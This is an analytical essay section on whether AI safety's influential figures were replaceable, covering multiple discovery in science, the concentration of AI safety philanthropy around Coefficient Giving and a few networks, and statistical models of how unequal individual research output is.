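The main reason to think most contributors were replaceable comes from the history of science. Multiple discovery, in which several people reach the same idea independently at about the same time, is common. The most famous case is the invention of calculus by Newton and Leibniz. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They argued that inventions come when a culture has accumulated the necessary parts, and that someone will usually be able to put them together.

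Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and lone discovery the exception that needs explaining. Some apparently lone discoveries had forgotten rivals, and others had rivals who abandoned their work when they heard that someone had finished first.

If Merton is right, losing one discoverer usually delays a discovery. But he thought that a great scientist makes many discoveries, each of which somebody else would have made eventually, so replacing one Lord Kelvin would take many people. Such a scientist could still make a great deal of work happen sooner. The same might be true in AI safety of someone who wrote on many topics, and delays might matter more there than in Kelvin's physics if advanced AI arrives before the work is finished.

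There is some evidence against replaceability. The LessWrong thread *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* asks for cases in which nobody else was anywhere close, on the grounds that researchers who want a large counterfactual impact should study those rather than discoveries that several people made independently. Plausible candidates include Emmy Noether's theorem connecting symmetries with conservation laws, and Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. Gödel's work also shows how quickly one discovery can make later ones replaceable. John von Neumann independently found the second incompleteness theorem after hearing Gödel announce the first.

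These cases are hard to verify. One participant in the same thread points out that a lone discovery can be confirmed only if people neglect it for a long time. Once a discovery has been accepted, nobody has a reason to make it again. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance were neglected until several scientists rediscovered them decades later, so Mendel was far ahead of everyone else but seems to have made little difference. Claude Shannon's information theory and Einstein's work had an enormous effect, but other scientists accepted them quickly, which perhaps suggests that their fields were ready for them. The clearest evidence of a lone discoverer therefore often comes from the cases where the discoverer made the least difference.

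The number of people working on a problem should matter as well. Suppose everyone in a field has the same 1% chance of hitting on a certain idea in a given decade, independently of the others. If one person finds it and has ten colleagues, the chance that at least one of them would also have found it is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

With 400 colleagues, roughly the size of the AI safety field in 2022, the chance that at least one of them would make the same discovery is 98%. In a small field, the discoverer will usually have no rival, even though we assume everyone is equally talented. Lone discoveries are therefore poor evidence of genius, and people of ordinary ability can be irreplaceable for a decade because hardly anyone else is working on the same problems.

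The calculation probably underestimates the large field's risk of missing an idea, because people who learned the subject from the same essays tend to miss the same ideas. It probably also overestimates that risk for the small field, because outsiders can have the idea too, and some had written about dangerous machines before the field existed. Even so, the replaceability view is much more convincing for the research of the 2020s than for the field's first years.

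The analogy with science also fits some contributions better than others. Newton and Leibniz could both find calculus because there was a correct answer to find. Techniques for training language models are similar, in that several teams can arrive at much the same one. But there is no such answer to what a research institute should work on first, whom it should hire or how its members should talk about risk. A substitute founder might have set up an institute in the same year and made all of those choices differently.

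## The case that influence followed money and networks

A substitute founder would have needed funding, and for most of AI safety's history very few people were willing to provide it. Some observers conclude that the prominent figures owed their influence more to money, introductions and jobs than to unusual ability. They agree with the replaceability argument that many people could have done the work, but add that only a few had the money and connections to do it. In their view, someone else with the same friends and the same donor would have become just as prominent.

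For example, Yudkowsky helped connect DeepMind with Thiel. Thiel was MIRI's lead donor and became DeepMind's first investor, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Yudkowsky needed to know someone rich to make the introduction, but he didn't need a theory of AI. However, he knew Thiel partly because his ideas interested Thiel, so even this case does not cleanly separate connections from ability.

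### How the community sustains itself

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) present a scholarly version of this view in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They treat the people worried about existential risk from AI as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and ask how it keeps going. They examine four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that community building and research reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a job in AI because of the group's discussions, and then reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings.

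Money matters in this account because it pays for the activities. Ahmed and colleagues argue that grants from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried helped bring the community's ideas into the mainstream in 2022. Tech Policy Press's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a broader claim by the editors of the journal issue that carried their paper, who think the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" constrains what computer scientists can publish. This claim concerns the whole discipline, so it is not much evidence about safety donors in particular.

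Ideas can spread through forums and prizes on their merits, so the argument that influence followed money depends on cases where funding changed what the field believed. Campos and Schiff offer one. They describe power shifting in 2015 and 2016 from MIRI's circle towards people who thought that alignment was less difficult and that AI would improve gradually, with Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky as the central figures. Karnofsky then built Open Philanthropy's AI programme, which had made $330 million in grants by 2023. Campos and Schiff think this money let Open Philanthropy spread its strategic preferences through research, training, conferences and new organisations. Ngo credits the same shift mainly to Christiano's writing.

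Amodei, Christiano and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential list of research topics, in 2016, the year Karnofsky's programme began. The programme's money can therefore hardly explain why they held their views, though it may explain why so many newcomers came to share them. Open Philanthropy also funded MIRI while disagreeing with much of its outlook, which suggests it was not trying to buy agreement.

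### Friends and colleagues

Transformer's criticism of the field's insularity focuses more on personal ties. One of its examples is METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models and began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading laboratories, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Christiano, who later joined the US government, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. The people who build, test, regulate and fund AI systems are often friends or former colleagues. None of this is improper, and Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled the conflicts in good faith. The magazine is partly in the same circle, since Coefficient is its main funder.

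Personal networks affect who gets jobs and whose ideas get attention. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that taking someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. To join the AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, people must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Both practices save time, but they also favour people who entered the field early or live in Berkeley.

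It is harder to show that donors and their friends steer the research itself. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model by studying its components, "misguided". He blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. That is one critic's opinion, and not every large institution shared the enthusiasm. Google DeepMind was reducing some of its work on the subject in the same week that Transformer published his criticism.

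Insiders have made similar complaints. Transformer describes a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, who mainly said that the community's big mistakes were arguing too theoretically and being too insular. Ngo said the community put too much emphasis on fundraising and back-room deals. He added that outsiders cannot easily tell sincere motives from false ones when both lead to the same results as deliberate power-seeking.

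In the community's defence, a field that outsiders dismiss will be insular even if its members don't want it to be. David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics thought alignment "very fringe". The commentator Anton Leicht also defends working through experts, because he thinks a badly run popular movement could make AI safety lose its credibility and could drop existential risk from its demands.

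### Who pays for AI safety

Funding is easier to measure than friendships. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, with the amount each gave in 2025 and is likely to give in 2026. Manifund is a small grantmaking platform and appears on its own list. The shares below are calculated from its figures.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 72% | $1,000m | 54% |
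| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250m | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 11% | $200m | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 6% | $64m | 3% |
| Macroscopic | $30m | 5% | $100m | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | $100m | 5% |
| Long-Term Future Fund and successor | $1.2m | 0.2% | $4m | 0.2% |
| Six others | $31m | 5% | $134m | 7% |

Manifund warns that many of these figures are guesses and that it counts some money twice, when one funder gives to another. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient adds up two public lists of grants, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a total of $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. Using that total instead lowers Coefficient's share only to 69%.

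Coefficient's share differs from Moskovitz and Tuna's because Coefficient also directs other donors' money. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and works closely with Coefficient, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025. If those donors also supplied about a fifth of its AI grants, the couple paid for about 58% of the 2025 total in the table.

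Tallinn was the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds until 2026. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts 86% of the fund's $34 million in 2025 under AI, and the fund accounted for about 5% of AI safety philanthropy that year. Moskovitz joined him in 2026. Of the $63 million recommended in that year's main round, Tallinn is paying $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29 million. Nearly all of the fund's growth has therefore come from Moskovitz, who was already the field's dominant donor.

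The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and was never large, giving about $5–6 million a year until 2024. Its importance is clearer from the number of grants it made, which was between 100 and 200 a year. Coefficient made 232 grants in 2025, averaging almost $1.8 million each. Comparing funders only by their share of the money overlooks the possibility that the smaller fund mattered more to someone who wanted $50,000 to spend a few months on research.

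The table largely excludes governments and companies. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts public money, which overtook philanthropy in about 2023, and about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups. Philanthropy has grown so much since 2023 that it may have retaken the lead. Company money is even harder to count. Nvidia has promised $250 million worth of computing time, rather than cash, to British safety and security research over five years. These totals also exclude what the laboratories spend on their own safety staff.

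Even the philanthropic total is uncertain. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that donors gave $9–15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI, several times the $168 million that Coefficient reports for its technical safety, security and fieldbuilding work in 2024. Either the estimate uses a broader definition of AI safety and security, or much of the money came from other donors, in which case Coefficient's share was smaller than it looks.

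### How few people decide

Few people choose the grants. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grant teams and estimates that 75 Coefficient staff work on AI safety, including support staff. Coefficient says that a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve part-time recommenders advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026.

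Lewars (2026) argues in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that one programme officer's decision at Coefficient can determine whether an organisation survives, because often no other funder could become its main supporter. Applicants adjust in advance, and Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Smaller funders usually follow Coefficient's judgement about which causes and organisations deserve attention. Lewars runs a firm that advises donors and manages a fund, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. But Coefficient itself concedes that the field's philanthropy is concentrated in it and Good Ventures, and that they have blind spots. For example, it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile.

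Some organisations depend on Coefficient more than they appear to. The research non-profit FAR.AI announced over $30 million of commitments from a "diverse" group of donors in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). A database entry copied by Longterm Wiki (2026) records that Coefficient gave FAR.AI a three-year grant of $28.7 million in September 2025. If the entry is right and the announcement includes that grant, Coefficient supplied nearly all of the money.

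A second and third funder can support good projects that the first wrongly rejects. Suppose, for illustration, that each funder has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project. With one funder, 40% of good projects would go unfunded. With three who judge independently, only about 6% (0.4³) would. If the other two simply copied the first, the share would still be 40%.

Having several independent funders also makes a harmful project more likely to get funded. If each funder has a 10% chance of wrongly backing it, the chance that at least one of three does is 27%. This is a version of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person able to act alone decides for everyone. Lewars answers that a handful of large funders who share their assessments would mostly avoid this. They might, but the more closely they coordinate, the more likely they are to reject the same good projects.

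### Two shocks

If influence follows money, people should lose influence when the money goes. Donors have tested this twice.

In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund announced that it aimed to give at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million across all its causes, well over what Open Philanthropy spent on technical safety in all of 2021, the peak year for that spending. In November the FTX exchange went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned, and grantees could no longer count on money they had been promised.

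Lewars calls FTX's collapse incredibly damaging, even though FTX was a fairly small part of effective altruist funding. Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards, and estimates that the field almost tripled in size between 2022 and 2025 support them. But the effect of the collapse is hard to isolate, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed. The field might have shrunk if the public had not suddenly become interested in AI.

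The second shock was more selective. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work, including many right-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds can suffer, outreach to secondary schools, and rationalist community institutions such as MIRI and LessWrong. These groups lost access to the field's largest donor, even though Open Philanthropy's staff had not necessarily judged their work to be poor. Coefficient still tells outside donors that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures declines to fund.

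The amount withdrawn is hard to establish, but Open Philanthropy's past grants to MIRI alone suggest that it was substantial for the groups affected. Tallinn's fund could not have replaced Good Ventures in general, because its yearly total rose only from $33 million in 2023 to $41 million in 2024 and then fell to $35 million.

MIRI remained influential, however. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025, and in February 2026 they hosted Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. In July 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, announced Lightcone Commons, a new system for distributing grants that is expected to give about $45 million in its first round. Its 15 evaluators include Yudkowsky, Soares, Scott Alexander and Ngo, and its donors include Moskovitz, who had planned to contribute about $5 million.

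This is evidence against the simple view that influence follows money. People whose institutions had lost their biggest donor kept their audience, and two years later the same donor was helping to pay for grants they advise on, so here the money followed the influence. Defenders of the view can reply that earlier grants had paid for the reputation, or that Yudkowsky's friends include other rich men. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory much harder to test.

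### Were the donors replaceable too?

Coefficient's chief executive defends its early giving by writing that very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the risks when it started in 2015, and that its grants jump-started the field. His best example is a training programme for new researchers, now called MATS. In 2019 it was a side project of some students connected with Stanford, and Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000. Its first cohort had five fellows, and cohorts now have around 100. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

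If this is right, criticising Moskovitz and Tuna for dominating the field is a bit unfair, because they dominated it simply by funding it. Campos and Schiff point out that the field had no university programmes, credentials or record of success, so early donors had to bet on individuals. That makes relying on friends' recommendations more excusable.

The claim that Open Philanthropy jump-started the field is less convincing for 2015. Musk's gift of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute that year was more than eight times what Open Philanthropy spent on technical safety, and Thiel and Tallinn had supported MIRI before then. Open Philanthropy added a lot of money every year for a decade, which no other donor on record seems to have been willing to do.

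Donors were easier to replace when the recipient was already famous. The best-known case is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which critics say sped up dangerous technology. Campos and Schiff report the defence that OpenAI would have raised the money slightly earlier or from someone else, while the grant gave Open Philanthropy some say over safety. That is probably right about the money, since OpenAI had launched with pledges of $1 billion. But this defence implies that the money made little difference, good or bad, and that any influence from the grant came from the access it provided.

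Smaller projects probably gained more alternatives to Open Philanthropy over time. By 2019 a student group that it refused could have tried the Long-Term Future Fund or Tallinn's new fund, though $250,000 would have been a large grant for the former. Small funders also sometimes find projects first. *Regranting in 2026* describes how ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy with a budget of $35,000 a year, received its first outside money through Manifund, which lets individuals called regrantors make grants on their own judgement. They gave it $38,000, and Coefficient supported it later. Manifund's supporters naturally cite its successes, but the case shows that the decisive funding did not always come from the largest donor.

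Money was also not the only scarce resource. Coefficient's chief executive says that a lack of talent and strategic clarity held back its early AI giving. When a donor cannot find enough people to fund, those people deserve more of the credit, just as a sole author deserves more than either of two possible funders. This counts against the money view for the years when the field's ideas took shape, because early donors could choose among the people who turned up but could not easily produce more of them.

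### New donors in 2025 and 2026

On Manifund's figures, Coefficient's share of the money will fall from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. A common measure of concentration, the effective number of funders, takes the whole list into account. If sᵢ is each funder's share of the total, it is

N = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

N is 10 when ten funders give equal amounts and 1 when a single funder gives all the money. The table's underlying figures give N = 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. Funding is becoming less concentrated, but it is still about as concentrated as it would be with three equal donors, even though Manifund lists 13.

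Coefficient's share of funding depends heavily on the estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund estimates the foundation's contribution at $250 million, and without it Coefficient's share would be 62%. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber defences and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients. An OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, leads the programme, and Manifund could name only three members of the team. The foundation is a new donor, but its ties to OpenAI make it a questionable remedy for concentrated funding in a field that critics already think is too close to the AI companies.

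The wealth of Anthropic's founders and staff could have a far larger effect. Lewars puts the potential windfall from AI companies at more than $37 billion and hopes that each of Anthropic's co-founders might start a foundation. Manifund's table of funders includes no such foundation, so most of this money has yet to appear, at least under its owners' names. When it does, it may not go to new institutions, because donors with little time like established grantmakers. Coefficient advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. It more than doubled its own technical safety, security and fieldbuilding grants in 2025 and was on track to do so again in 2026, with over $1 billion, although Lewars doubts that any large grantmaker can increase its giving that quickly.

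Some of the new funders also draw on existing money or professional networks. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, made about 1,250 grants in 2026, more than the table's other funders usually make in a year. It had received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025, and in September 2026 it took over Coefficient's programme for people changing careers. Lowe Lundin heads the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund and also evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who heads another fund, sits on the advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme.

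Other new funders look more independent. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years through his own foundation. Government institutes have their own budgets, although the British institute's £27 million Alignment Project also draws on money from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several of the field's existing philanthropic funders. An applicant whom Coefficient rejects in 2026 can apply to more funders than in 2016, but someone at the next funder may well know why Coefficient rejected them.

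## How unequal individual contributions are

Donors who back a few exceptional people are betting that some people contribute far more than others. Pace assumed the same when he called impact heavy-tailed. But heavy-tailed distributions range from slightly to extremely unequal, so whether a dozen people could account for most of AI safety's influence depends on how unequal contributions to the field are.

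### How heavy is heavy?

A common model of unequal outcomes is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve. It tends to appear when many independent factors multiply. For example, a paper's influence might be roughly its author's skill times the importance of the problem times the luck of its timing.

One number, s, determines how unequal a log-normal distribution is. It is the standard deviation of the logarithm. To find the share of the total that belongs to the top fraction p, let z be the point on a standard bell curve that cuts off the top p (2.33 for the top 1%), and let Φ(x) be the proportion of the curve that lies below x. The share is

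Φ(s − z)

This works because adding up output is like counting people, with each person weighted by their output. In a log-normal distribution, this weighting shifts the bell curve up by s standard deviations without changing its shape, so more of it lies above the cut-off.

| s | Output at the 99th percentile, relative to the median | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 times | 3% |
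| 1 | 10 times | 9% |
| 2 | 105 times | 37% |
| 3 | 1,070 times | 75% |

Mathematicians would call all four of these heavy-tailed, so the label alone means little.

If individual output follows a log-normal distribution, the top 1% of people produce more than half of the total only if s, the standard deviation of log output, is greater than 2.33. At that level, someone at the 99th percentile produces about 220 times as much as the median person. AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, so its top 1% would be 11 people. Under this model, a dozen people could account for most of the output of a field that size only if that ratio were roughly 220 or more.

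Multiplying factors does not guarantee anything so extreme. Suppose output depends on five independent factors, each with an s of 0.3, so that being one standard deviation above the middle on a factor raises output by 35%. The s of the product is 0.3 × √5, or 0.67, and the top 1% of people produce only 5% of the total.

Some people prefer to model impact with a power law, in which the proportion of people whose impact exceeds any high level x is proportional to x^(−α), with α greater than 1. The top fraction p of people then accounts for p^(1 − 1/α) of the total impact. The top 1% account for 10% when α is 2 and 53% when α is 1.16, so here too the answer depends on measuring α.

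### Daniel and Todd's review

*How much does performance differ between people?* (2021) collects such measurements from many occupations. Max Daniel wrote it with Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, and did most of his work on it at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. They found that in areas with heavy tails, such as scientific citations, start-up valuations, income and media sales, the top 1% account for between 4% and over 80% of the total. On the log-normal model, that means an s of about 0.6 to 3.2. In simpler jobs, such as cook or mail carrier, they put the share of the top 1% at 3–3.7%.

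The review probably overstates how much output varies between workers in simpler jobs, such as cooking. It assumes that performance in these jobs follows a normal distribution, and it gives the top 1% of workers 3% of the output. Both can be true only if the standard deviation is three-quarters of the mean, in which case about one cook in eleven would have negative output. Daniel and Todd do ask readers to check any number before relying heavily on it.

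All of these figures measure what people turned out to achieve (ex-post performance). A donor or an employer needs to know what an observer could have predicted beforehand (ex-ante performance). Past citations predict a scientist's later citations and awards such as the Nobel Prize, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, predict later achievement in mathematics. However, Daniel and Todd point out that a correlation does not show how unequal the predictions are. The most promising 1% might be expected to produce 3% of the work, or 30%.

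They suggested that people who are unsure should act as if the tail were somewhat heavy. For example, if a donor thinks the most promising 1% are equally likely to produce 4% or 40% of the total, the expected share is 22%. Their best guess was that heavy-tailed differences in expected performance, as judged in advance, are widespread in complex work whose results can vary enormously. But after the review they were "a little less confident" that very heavy tails are widespread, and they thought common arguments for the idea were often too quick.

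Commenters objected to the measures. In one of the review's examples, the top 1% of bestselling writers spend over 25 times as long on the New York Times list as the typical bestselling writer. One commenter suspected that these writers and their marketing teams were only slightly better than the rest, but that the winner takes most of the sales. He thought citations worked the same way, because researchers tend to cite the same paper even when the next best is nearly as good. Another commenter argued that a funder who backs a slightly weaker scientist may lose little, since the best scientist can build on that person's work.

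Daniel replied that people who want to improve the world should care about results, whether they come from talent, resources or luck. That is a fair answer if the results are lives saved, but a poor defence of citation counts. If two papers contain the same finding and one gets all the citations, the other could have informed the field just as well.

### Skill and luck in scientific careers

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate a scientist's ability from luck. They studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper received within ten years of publication. They found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn, a chemist,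 did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

Luck alone could not explain the differences between careers, since some physicists had consistently more citations per paper than others. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed the model

c = Q × p

where c is a paper's citations, p is the potential of the project, which they treat as luck, and Q is a factor that stays the same throughout a scientist's career. They estimated the variance of the logarithm of p at 0.93 and that of Q at 0.21. Luck therefore accounts for about 82% of the variation between papers on this logarithmic scale, and the scientist for 18%.

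For Q, s is the square root of 0.21, or 0.46. A physicist at the 99th percentile of Q can expect 2.9 times as many citations per paper as the median physicist, and the top 1% would have about 3% of all expected citations if everyone wrote the same number of papers. Physicists with a high Q also tended to write slightly more papers. Including the number of papers raises s to 0.85 and the top 1%'s share to about 7%, which is still far less than half.

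This probably understates the inequality, because it leaves out everyone who gave up physics early. A high Q also matters more for rare successes. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect one to reach 30 citations, whereas the best of 100 papers by someone with a Q of 10 should reach about 250. Q is also fairly predictable. Sinatra and colleagues estimated it from each scientist's first 20 papers to forecast their later h-index, the largest number h for which someone has h papers with at least h citations each. The forecast was within the model's margin of error for 71% of scientists.

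It is less clear what Q measures. Its inventors admit they do not know how much it depends on education, institution or the size of the research community, and that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected those factors instead of ability. *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) argues that a high Q may reflect a talent for marketing more than for doing better work. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) also warns against reading Q as ability, partly because experiments have shown that popularity can diverge from quality. An alignment researcher at a famous laboratory might have a high Q because of the laboratory's computers and audience, and lose it after leaving.

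### The missing data on AI safety

No published study seems to have measured how unequally citations or output are spread among AI safety researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) has the closest data, covering 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences. Only 22% of the 20,690 authors had written more than one of these papers. That suggests a core of regular contributors and many occasional ones, although the figures combine two fields and leave out preprints and forum posts, where much early alignment work appeared.

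Roytburg and Miller also tested how the co-author network changes when its best-connected members are removed. Before any removals, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Removing the top 100 of 4,564 authors raised this to 85.8%, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7%. So a few hundred people provide much of the contact between the two fields. But the test cannot show whom their co-authors would have worked with instead.

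*What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of 200 papers, suggests that "a handful of superstar researchers" have an outsize influence on who collaborates with whom. This too measures how well connected people are, not how much they contribute.

Other counts are by institution or country. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* examined about 2,300 safety papers. Google DeepMind appeared on 107 of them, more than OpenAI or Anthropic but under 5% of the total. Only about 600 had a confirmed link to any of the safety organisations or funders it tracked. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that American organisations had authors on 30% of AI safety articles and on 44% of the most-cited 10%. Output looks fairly dispersed on these measures, but a few people within these institutions could still be dominant.

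A ranking of individuals would depend on which papers count as safety research. A commenter on the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of research on making transformative AI safe, complained that it omitted a paper with four times as many citations as a similar one it included. The main difference he could see was that the included paper had co-authors at DeepMind. He admitted to being biased, but thought that Aditi Raghunathan and Dan Hendrycks, neither of whom is among the fourteen usual names, would be at or near the top in most years if the database counted all their relevant work.

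Neighbouring fields suggest roughly what a proper count might find. *Whose fairness?* (2026) reports that articles on AI bias have a median of 9 citations and a mean of 93.5. If citations follow a log-normal distribution, the mean divided by the median is e^(s²/2), so s is about 2.2 and the top 1% of articles hold about 44% of the citations. In Sinatra's physics papers, the top 1% hold about 10%. But the articles on AI bias differ in age as well as quality, and if luck matters as much as it does in physics, researchers will be much less unequal than articles.

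*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that researchers in five AI subfields have a median h-index of around 10, and that only a few have an h-index of 50 or above. An h-index of 10 requires at least 100 citations and one of 50 requires at least 2,500, so citations are more unequal than the h-index makes them look.

### What very high pay shows

AI companies seem to think researchers differ enormously. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the best-paid researchers at leading labs earn over $30 million a year, more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues and over a hundred times as much as a typical postdoc. If pay tracked ability, a handful of people would be worth hundreds of others.

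Epoch AI thinks most of this gap could exist even if the best people were only slightly better than the rest. It draws on the economist Sherwin Rosen's theory of superstars, in which small differences in skill lead to large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a huge market and several weaker workers cannot replace one strong one. For example, hardly anyone remembers who finished 0.12 seconds behind Usain Bolt in the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics.

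Both conditions seem to hold in AI. The same few models serve nearly a billion ChatGPT users. Laboratories also have limited computing power, so extra researchers cannot simply run more experiments. In Epoch AI's example, a laboratory can run ten large experiments at once. A superstar would learn something from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they would learn from the same two.

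Suppose a model earns $20 billion a year, and the best researcher's choices make it 0.5% more valuable than the runner-up's would. The difference is worth about $100 million a year, so an enormous salary is rational even though the runner-up would have delivered 99.5% of the value. An employer may also be willing to pay more than the researcher's work is worth to society, because some of what it gains in a race comes at its competitors' expense. Epoch AI adds that top researchers may know valuable trade secrets and manage large teams, and says that nobody has a good way to measure researchers' quality.

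There is also evidence that pay depends on where people work. In a 2026 study of 42,000 AI researchers, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. This gap has grown fivefold since 2001, and the difference in talent between the two comparable groups is unlikely to have grown as much.

### Is impact really a power law?

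In March 2024 an effective altruist published the essay *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, originally titled "There are no massive differences in impact between individuals". She accepted that it matters a great deal whether an action helps, does nothing or does harm. But she denied that some helpful people are orders of magnitude more important than others, because every outcome depends on many contributors. Her example was an American president, who can achieve little without the cooperation of thousands of people. She also worried that believing in a few saviours encourages arrogance and makes people undervalue voting, teaching and other work that matters only when many do it.

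One participant replied that she seemed to have moral reasons for wanting impact to be equal, and that her factual arguments were weaker. There is only one president, while Congress has over 500 members, so the president must matter far more than the average member. Another participant guessed that the president matters 30 to 100 times as much. Even the higher figure would not make the president dominant, because the president would still have less than a sixth of the combined influence of the president and the 535 members of Congress.

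The same participant made this point with incomes. Some people earn far more than others, and anyone giving career advice should know that, but no small group earns most of the money. He guessed that, among people trying to do good through their work, someone at the 99.99th percentile has between 100 and 10,000 times the impact of the median person. On the log-normal model, the top 1% would then account for between 14% and 56% of the total. So someone can firmly believe in heavy tails without thinking that a few people do most of the good. He added that searching for the best options is worthwhile even if they are only twice as good as the rest.

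A commenter also cited the tens of millions of dollars that firms pay some executives and machine learning researchers, but Epoch AI's argument makes this much weaker evidence. By the end of the month the author had softened her conclusions, though she still endorsed most of the essay. She was right that credit is hard to divide, but the fact that impact is hard to measure is not evidence that it is equal.

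### The gap between the best and the runner-up

Most of these arguments compare exceptional people with the median. For counterfactual impact, the relevant comparison is with whoever would have done the work instead, who may be exceptional too. In Wiblin's simulation for 80,000 Hours, the best of many applicants was typically about 0.3 standard deviations ahead of the second best. If ability is log-normal, the runner-up would therefore produce roughly

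e^(−0.3s)

of what the best applicant would. This is 87% when s is 0.46, as it is for the physicists' Q, and 74% when s is 1. When s is 2.33, and the top 1% produce half of everything, it is still 50%. Even in such an unequal field, an employer whose best applicant turns down a job would lose only half of that person's output, as long as the runner-up takes the job and has nothing else useful to do.

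Some employers report gaps that large. In *If you lose your top choice due to insufficient salary*, the main recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism writes that she cannot remember ever finding the top two candidates indistinguishable. The better one often seems to her perhaps twice as valuable, and sometimes the gap is so large that the centre leaves the post empty. Taken literally, a factor of two implies an s of about 2.3. But these are predictions about applicants, not measurements of their work.

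In research, unlike in a job with a queue of applicants, the runner-up is usually already working on something, so a researcher's counterfactual impact depends on whether the runner-up would have found the same thing. Suppose two teams are developing the same training technique. One publishes in March and gets 2,000 citations, while the other publishes in May and gets 100. The first team looks twenty times as productive by citations, but without it the field would have had the technique only two months later. A third researcher might get 30 citations for work that nobody else would have attempted for ten years, and have a larger counterfactual impact than either team.

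## Whether concern about AI extinction risk would have arisen without its early advocates

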